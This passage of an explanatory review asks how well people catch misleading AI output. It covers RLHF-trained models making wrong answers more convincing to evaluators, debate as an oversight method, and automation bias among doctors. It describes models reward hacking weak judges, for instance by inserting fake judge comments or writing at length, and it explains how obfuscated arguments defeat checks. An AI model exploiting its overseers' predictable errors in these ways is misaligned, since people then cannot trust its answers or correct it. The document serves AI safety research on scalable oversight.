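| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by up to 24.1 percentage points in the reading task and 18.3 in programming. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers.

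Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors judging the model's answers after RLHF, so a few gullible people could not have produced this result. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540).

The models' wrong answers changed after RLHF. Before it, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence included believable statistics, and its errors of cause and effect were subtler. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its incorrect programs had typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after RLHF some passed all three to five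 of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them.

Evaluators had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes, so even a professional editor had to judge the argument after reading perhaps a fifth of the text. The experiment therefore shows how capable people do when they can't check properly. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results can't show whether more capable people would have done better.

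### Was this ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended" sophistry because they say they used a standard RLHF procedure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and disagree.

In the reading task, the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the story. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, about a tenth of the length of an average one. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these fragments contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. The model could therefore hardly raise p in the formula, and the reward model could hardly have rewarded it for doing so. Making errors more convincing was almost the only way left to score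 higher. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the resulting models picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering instead of afterward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared, in that a higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

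The missing text may not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details such as the choice of model or the wording of the instructions, which makes it weak evidence of what RLHF does in general.

In the programming task, the training setup cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, or the reading task with the task-specific reward.

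Wen and colleagues reply that they limited the information deliberately. They argue that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article either, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies also cut texts short. They add that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception. The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training, because evaluators are often in a hurry, but few developers would knowingly ask a model about a story and withhold the part with the answer.

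Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. Their critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces sophistry. It does much less to weaken the finding that qualified people approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had become good at defending them. The evaluators were judging the same arguments regardless of how the model learned to make them.

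### Experienced programmers with more time

Ten minutes may be too short for a hard program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and paid other contractors to review the programs. The reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and consult manuals. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

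Even so, ChatGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, and so did CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. Intelligence might help with the hardest bugs, but lack of thoroughness and knowledge mattered more.

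Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so people may be more useful for rejecting bad objections than for thinking of good ones.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about programming, that one person had already rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases found a flaw serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without criticism, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because it had picked out the suspicious answers and incorrect objections may have persuaded some reviewers.

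AI help does not always improve a review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI comments had redirected their attention. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI fixed more bugs correctly and submitted fewer wrong fixes than programmers with it. The paper conjectures that people who know a programming language very well develop an instinct, which beginners lack, for spotting what a model has made up.

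### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In many experiments, researchers have tested doctors for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. They can plant a wrong diagnosis and see who accepts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, ordinary medical references or both. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% used ChatGPT.

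For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

The trial had no group without AI, and the comparison group received correct advice, so some of the difference between the groups may come from losing good help rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

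#### How the advice is presented

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and no time limit. Some worked alone, and the rest received diagnoses from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's (its top choice, in the case of the list) when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, and when both were wrong. The d′ values are calculated from these rates.

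| Form of advice | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.79 |
| List of five | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.84 |

Detailed reasoning did not make wrong diagnoses more convincing to these radiologists, whereas conversation made the model in Jones's experiments much more persuasive to students. The difference may be that radiologists can check each step against what they know. The list misled them much more, perhaps because its five options seemed to cover every possibility.

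The rates for wrong advice are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always on the same ones. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without its help. On the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in accuracy.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Someone who accepted all its advice would have been more accurate than the average specialist without catching any of its errors. As models improve, human reviewers can therefore lower average accuracy even if they catch some dangerous mistakes.

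### Experts compared with novices

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest comparison, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
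|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seemed to improve accuracy by less than three points when the suggestions were good, but by almost 26 when they were bad, so researchers testing a reliable system could easily conclude that experts are unnecessary. Yet even the very experienced readers misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Each group had only about nine people, and a system that is wrong on 30% of cases may be unrealistic, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

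Results are less consistent across the 45 experiments that Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Among the studies that compared experts with non-experts, AI helped both about equally in nine, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts in five studies, and another five found no clear difference. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

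Experts can follow advice less often without judging it better. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the esophagus with help from AI. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after the AI made a correct suggestion, and experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Experts who distrust AI in general will avoid some of its errors but also reject help they need.

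Experts sometimes need little help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the less experienced doctors' gain.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Specialists can often spot errors in fluent answers about their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts examined a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. All ten pointed out incorrect answers without being told what to look for, and five were concerned about plausible statements that would mislead non-experts. Many of the errors were in details that are hard to check by reasoning alone, such as a wrong value, a misused term or a misread figure. The study recorded only the errors that experts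 noticed, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a model can supply even when the answer is wrong.

Noticing an error may also have little effect on what an expert does. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts agreed much less with ratings containing planted errors than with correct ones. But they revised their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% after a correct rating. If they had acted on their doubts, they would have moved toward the AI's ratings mainly when those were correct.

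### What expertise adds to intelligence

These studies compare people by experience, specialty or training, not by intelligence. In the mammography experiment, though, the 26-point difference between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists probably comes mostly from what they have learned. All of them got through medical school, and there is no obvious reason why the very experienced ones should be much more intelligent.

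An expert can often form an opinion before considering the machine's. A radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms can check the machine's suggestion against their own reading, which even a brilliant beginner may be unable to do. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images. Those with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

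Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first would make better use of their independent knowledge, but it may make them resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterward.

Intelligence should matter more when the evaluator has to work something out on the spot, such as what an unfamiliar program does. It also helps people acquire expertise faster. But neither intelligence nor expertise is much use without time to apply it. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists assessed half of the images under a time limit, which made them rely more on the AI. The time limit didn't make them abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often (they did so about 7% of the time overall), but the resulting errors were larger. According to *Cognitive reshaping and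 resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Almost all the medical evidence concerns ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers planted. No one had trained those systems to get wrong diagnoses past a radiologist, so experts may do worse against a model that has had such training. Experts' habits could even make it easier for a model to learn to mislead them. Most of the programmers in Wen's study sensibly tried a few simple cases, so the training could reward programs that worked on simple cases and failed on others.

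With more time, a programmer could make the check harder to exploit by writing a slow but obviously correct solution to the same puzzle and comparing it with the model's program on thousands of random inputs. This takes training more than brilliance, and a model rewarded for passing that test would have to write programs that work on nearly all of those inputs.

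## Judges of debates between AI systems

A programmer with a slow but correct solution can test a model's program against it without trusting anyone. Many questions can't be tested this way, so a reviewer needs help finding the errors. In AI debate, a second AI system provides this help and wins by exposing the first one's mistakes.

### What the judge has to do

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems make short statements and a judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the systems only for winning. If, as the proposal assumes, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and the judge can get correct answers to questions they could not have answered alone.

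Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is far too many for the judge to count, and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They repeat this with that half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. As long as Bob can always tell which half contains the error, a highly intelligent judge has almost no advantage over a patient one.

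Irving and colleagues also give a general version of this result, in which a simple program H replaces the judge. If H only checks an answer x, it can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H approves?" If an opponent can reply with y, H can settle harder questions of the form "is there an x that H approves whatever y the opponent gives?" Each further turn extends the question by one more reply. With enough turns and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. H doesn't have to become more capable, because the debaters supply the extra power. However, human judges make mistakes, and the proof assumes that H never does.

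Everyday questions also require more of the judge. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after hearing "Bali" would have felt sure without knowing about the passport. Judges therefore need to wait patiently for objections, recognize good ones, and be willing to change their minds. Even that may not be enough on questions such as which immigration policy is better. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer to such questions.

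### The case for studying judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell propose searching for "superjudges," by analogy with the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. These amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought, which improved with practice and worked even better in teams. If judging debates is a similar skill, an intelligence test would be only a rough way to choose judges.

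Irving and Askell ask whether training improves judges, and whether researchers can identify good ones without knowing the right answers, for example by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time. They also ask whether someone who judges well in one field judges well in others. This matters because people would use debate mainly on questions where nobody can check the verdict.

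In an informal trial they ran, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Letting the judge ask questions solved the problem in a second debate.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others were researchers on the project. The judge had to answer a question about a science-fiction story without reading it. The debaters had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after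 a consultancy with a single adviser.

In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. More patience might have prevented those errors. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, about half of the errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Judges hadn't read the story, so they couldn't recover that evidence by reasoning.

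When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate was no better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) got better results with language models as debaters, and its human judges outperformed its AI judges in every format. In consultancy, however, stronger advisers seem to make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which this happened because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often.

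### Judges who start with mistaken beliefs

Judges are unlikely to have strong opinions about an obscure science-fiction story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after each kind of session.

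| Judge's views | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups equally. But the skeptics were almost as accurate as the others before the debates, so their general views had not misled them much about these claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief.

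The groups differed more when a lone consultant argued against their first answer. Judges with mainstream views switched 77.5% of the time when the consultant was right and 60.5% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.5. Skeptics switched 72.1% of the time when it was right and 39.1% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.9. Distrust may have helped the skeptics resist false advice without making them reject much true advice. But each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, and the difference in overall accuracy between the groups after consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

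Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and recruited roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs about them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

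That contrast is less clear than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy might have risen because some judges guessed again. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. These models could probably already answer most of the questions correctly. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An able judge may therefore gain less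 from a given debate simply because they need less help.

Neither study reports whether more intelligent judges did better. Carro and colleagues found that after a debate, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate when both sides have the same facts. The debates were about four short mysteries, in which a student, a necklace, a briefcase or a trophy went missing. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused a plausible innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, and neither could invent evidence. Judges read the debate but not the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the culprit.

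The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques. Half the time they rewrote the truthful side, which let them separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. They recruited 400 people from 35 countries, each of whom judged a single debate, and analyzed the answers of 369 after excluding those who had read too fast or couldn't recall the story.

| Technique | What the rewritten side did | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% range |
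|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around facts it had stated at the start | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, but together they shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (range 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side rewritten to use them. This is half the gap between the 67% of judges who chose the first speaker when that speaker used the rhetoric and the 50% who did when the second speaker used it. In unaltered debates, 71% chose the first speaker, so the rhetoric may have helped only the second speaker. That comparison is uncertain because only 72 people judged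 unaltered debates.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and moved none away, so their result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It may still understate what a trained debater could do, because training would select the winners from far more variations.

The truth had almost no advantage in this experiment. Judges were right about 51% of the time, with or without the rhetoric, compared with 84% in the study by Michael and colleagues. The debates were short, and the judges couldn't ask questions. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, so the false accusation may have been easier to argue in some stories.

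Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But the order was fixed within each story, and the truthful side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order.

#### Experience and noticing the rhetoric

The researchers did not measure judges' cognitive ability. They asked about education but did not analyze its effect. They did compare judges by self-reported experience. Those who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. Those most familiar with detective stories did worse than those least familiar (42% against 58%), though this difference was only just statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Familiarity with the technique used in a debate did not affect how often judges sided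 with the debater using it.

Few judges could tell when a debater was using these techniques. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one (d′ < 0.2). The 30% who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it less often than other judges (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Even if they noticed the rhetoric first, discounting it would not have made them more accurate, because the truthful side used it as often as the other side.

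Attention to evidence seemed to help more. Judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, where marks in the carpet pointed to the thief. In the story about the missing student, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

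Even an 8.6-point shift could matter, because a system in training can repeat whatever wins. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false claims. If these errors are random lapses of attention, a lying debater can't plan for them and wins about one time in 20. If the judge instead believes any claim attributed to an official report, and 5% of ordinary false claims cite one, the debater can cite one every time and almost always win.

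Higher intelligence protects a judge less when a debater can find the judge's predictable errors. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, a liar who depends on random lapses wins one debate in 100 instead of one in 20, but a liar who has found a predictable error may still win nearly every time. A more intelligent judge has fewer weaknesses, and some of them may not matter for the question under debate. But testing the judge on ordinary questions would greatly underestimate the risk.

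The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly argues in a forum post that people may answer most ordinary questions correctly, but trained debaters could steer them toward unusual questions that they usually get wrong. The institute suggests letting one debater overrule the judge on a small share of questions. The other debater could then win only with an argument that still holds if a few judgments are wrong, whichever ones they are. One commenter objected that nobody can measure how often judges are wrong on questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers to compare the judges' answers with.

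#### What happened when researchers trained the debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They rewarded the model for convincing the judge and used the correct answers only to measure its accuracy. When trained without an opponent, the model soon began exploiting the judge, for instance by inserting fake comments from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

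Adding a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up as training continued. Rewarding correct answers directly brought accuracy to 77.3%.

Debate alone did not protect the judge from manipulation. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting its objections to 150 words, although a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

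Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The models then learned to exploit the judge faster, as one would expect if ability protects a judge. Letting the first debater answer the critic made up for most of the loss in accuracy. These judges were language models, so the result may not apply to people, but it suggests that another round of debate can sometimes compensate for a weaker judge.

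Judges also have to improve as fast as the debaters do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate worked best of the four for a given gap in ability, but all of them worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Several judges

Several judges can correct each other's errors if the errors differ. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 71%. But if each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of seven will be right about 29% of the time. Voting also helps little when all the judges share a weakness, because an argument that exploits it will win all their votes.

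In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, individual judges were right 61% of the time after a debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident judges were given more weight. Most of the improvement therefore came from the debate, and voting added only a few points. Discussing the case with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

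In their experiments with panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion more often than an incorrect one (17% against 9%). In panels of different models, the pattern reversed (11% against 28%), and discussion improved accuracy. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Human judges differ more than copies of one model do, but a panel with the same training might still share enough errors for one argument to mislead them all.

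### Arguments that nobody can check

Even a judge with no biases to exploit can fail to identify the truth when faced with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that nobody can locate. Suppose one system defends a bridge design with a chain of 1,000 calculations, one of which is wrong. The opposing system concludes correctly from similar bridges that the design is unsafe, but it can't find the mistake. The first system may not be able to find the mistake either, so questioning that system won't help.

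Debate worked for prime numbers because Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the error. With an obfuscated argument, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest debater can only guess at random. A random pick from the 1,000 calculations will miss the error 999 times out of 1,000. When it misses, the judge will check a correct calculation and have more reason to believe the dishonest debater.

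If one of an argument's 1,000 calculations is wrong, a judge with time to check ten chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. A judge who works ten times as fast has a 10% chance, and so will still accept 90% of such arguments.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a different debate format to address this problem. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such debates. In the bridge case, intelligence would probably help a judge most if it led them to a test that doesn't rely on the calculations, such as loading a scale model until it breaks.

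## Training against manipulation compared with raw ability

Raising people's intelligence is hard, but teaching them how misleading arguments work may take only a few minutes. If such a lesson protects people as well as high intelligence does, it is a much easier safeguard to provide.

### How inoculation works

William McGuire, who proposed the two-stage model of persuasion, also developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He started from "cultural truisms," beliefs that people have never heard anyone question, such as that it is good to brush one's teeth after every meal. People hold these beliefs confidently but have no practice defending them, so a critic can easily shake them. McGuire reasoned, by analogy with vaccination, that someone who has seen a weak attack on a belief, along with an answer to it, should be better prepared for a strong attack.

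*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes inoculation as a forewarning that someone may try to mislead people, combined with a refutation that explains in advance why the misleading claim is wrong. The warning makes people realize that their belief is open to attack. Theorists call this realization threat, and it should motivate people to prepare their own defenses. McGuire found that protection extended to arguments the lesson had not mentioned, which refutation alone would not explain. More threat doesn't necessarily produce more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that people need only enough threat to start defending themselves.

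McGuire's method can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. A cult leader, for example, can inoculate followers by telling them what critics will say and why the critics are wrong. Many modern versions reduce this problem by teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques rather than to defend a particular belief. Passive versions supply the counterarguments, while active versions ask people to come up with their own.

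### A game about fake news

The best-known modern version is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players pose as producers of fake news and win followers by using six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarizing groups, impersonating others, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, found that players rated false posts as less reliable after playing than before.

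Lower ratings for false posts could mean that players had become more discerning or just more suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed the existing data to separate these effects. When the true and false items were comparable, players were more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling true from false.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists these results alongside newer ones. The list includes *Good News about Bad News*, a trial by Basol and colleagues; a study of 1,002 Indian adults by Iyengar and colleagues; and *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, in which Leder, Schellinger and colleagues had some players practice with feedback after the game. The table shows how much players' test scores changed from before the game to after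 it, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Gain in discernment | Increase in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | About 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| *Good News about Bad News* | 198, including a control group | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leder and colleagues, game alone | 2,558 across both versions | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.35 |
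| Leder and colleagues, game and feedback | 2,558 across both versions | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Seabrooke and colleagues doubt both of the larger gains in discernment. In the first evaluation, the true items were famous news stories that players already rated near the top of the scale, while the researchers had invented the false ones. In the Indian study, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterward, so the later set may have been easier.

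To check this, Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and reversed the order of the two sets for half of them. Discernment didn't improve, and overall suspicion didn't change reliably. But if the later set was easier, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved, and they didn't. The large gain in the original Indian study therefore remains unexplained.

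*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence that the game makes players more suspicious. Four teams of Canadian undergraduates repeated the trial by Basol and colleagues on a total of 353 students, with more true tweets. After the game, players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true ones by 0.51. Students who played Tetris instead showed no such drop.

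Most people may not need to become more suspicious. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 papers covering 194,438 participants, found that people usually distinguish true news from false quite well. In 203 of 303 comparisons, participants made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

#### The defenders' reply

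*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and concludes that both games and videos improve discernment without making people more suspicious in general. This is far more data than the critics had, but Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all of it comes from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining them doesn't remove it.

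An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also supports inoculation. It found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20). General suspicion could not produce both effects. However, the meta-analysis covered many methods besides games. For the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had also examined, it found mostly negative effects on belief in real news, according to Seabrooke and colleagues.

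The Bad News game by itself probably increases people's suspicion of news more than their ability to tell true news from false. Other kinds of inoculation may work better, and adding feedback seems to help a little. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game teaches too little about recognizing true news, and that the warning signs it teaches also appear in reliable sources. For example, reputable newspapers published highly polarized coverage of COVID-19.

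### From recognizing a trick to resisting it

Short videos are easier to distribute than games. In a 2022 project, Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks, several of which are classic forms of sophistry. After watching a video, people were better at telling posts that used the technique from neutral ones. The researchers then ran two videos as YouTube advertisements and asked some viewers a test question within a day. Viewers recognized the technique about five percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video.

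The YouTube viewers were in their usual surroundings, but the question still prompted them to look for a technique. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use the lesson without a prompt. Across four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the video about emotional language or an unrelated one, and continued scrolling.

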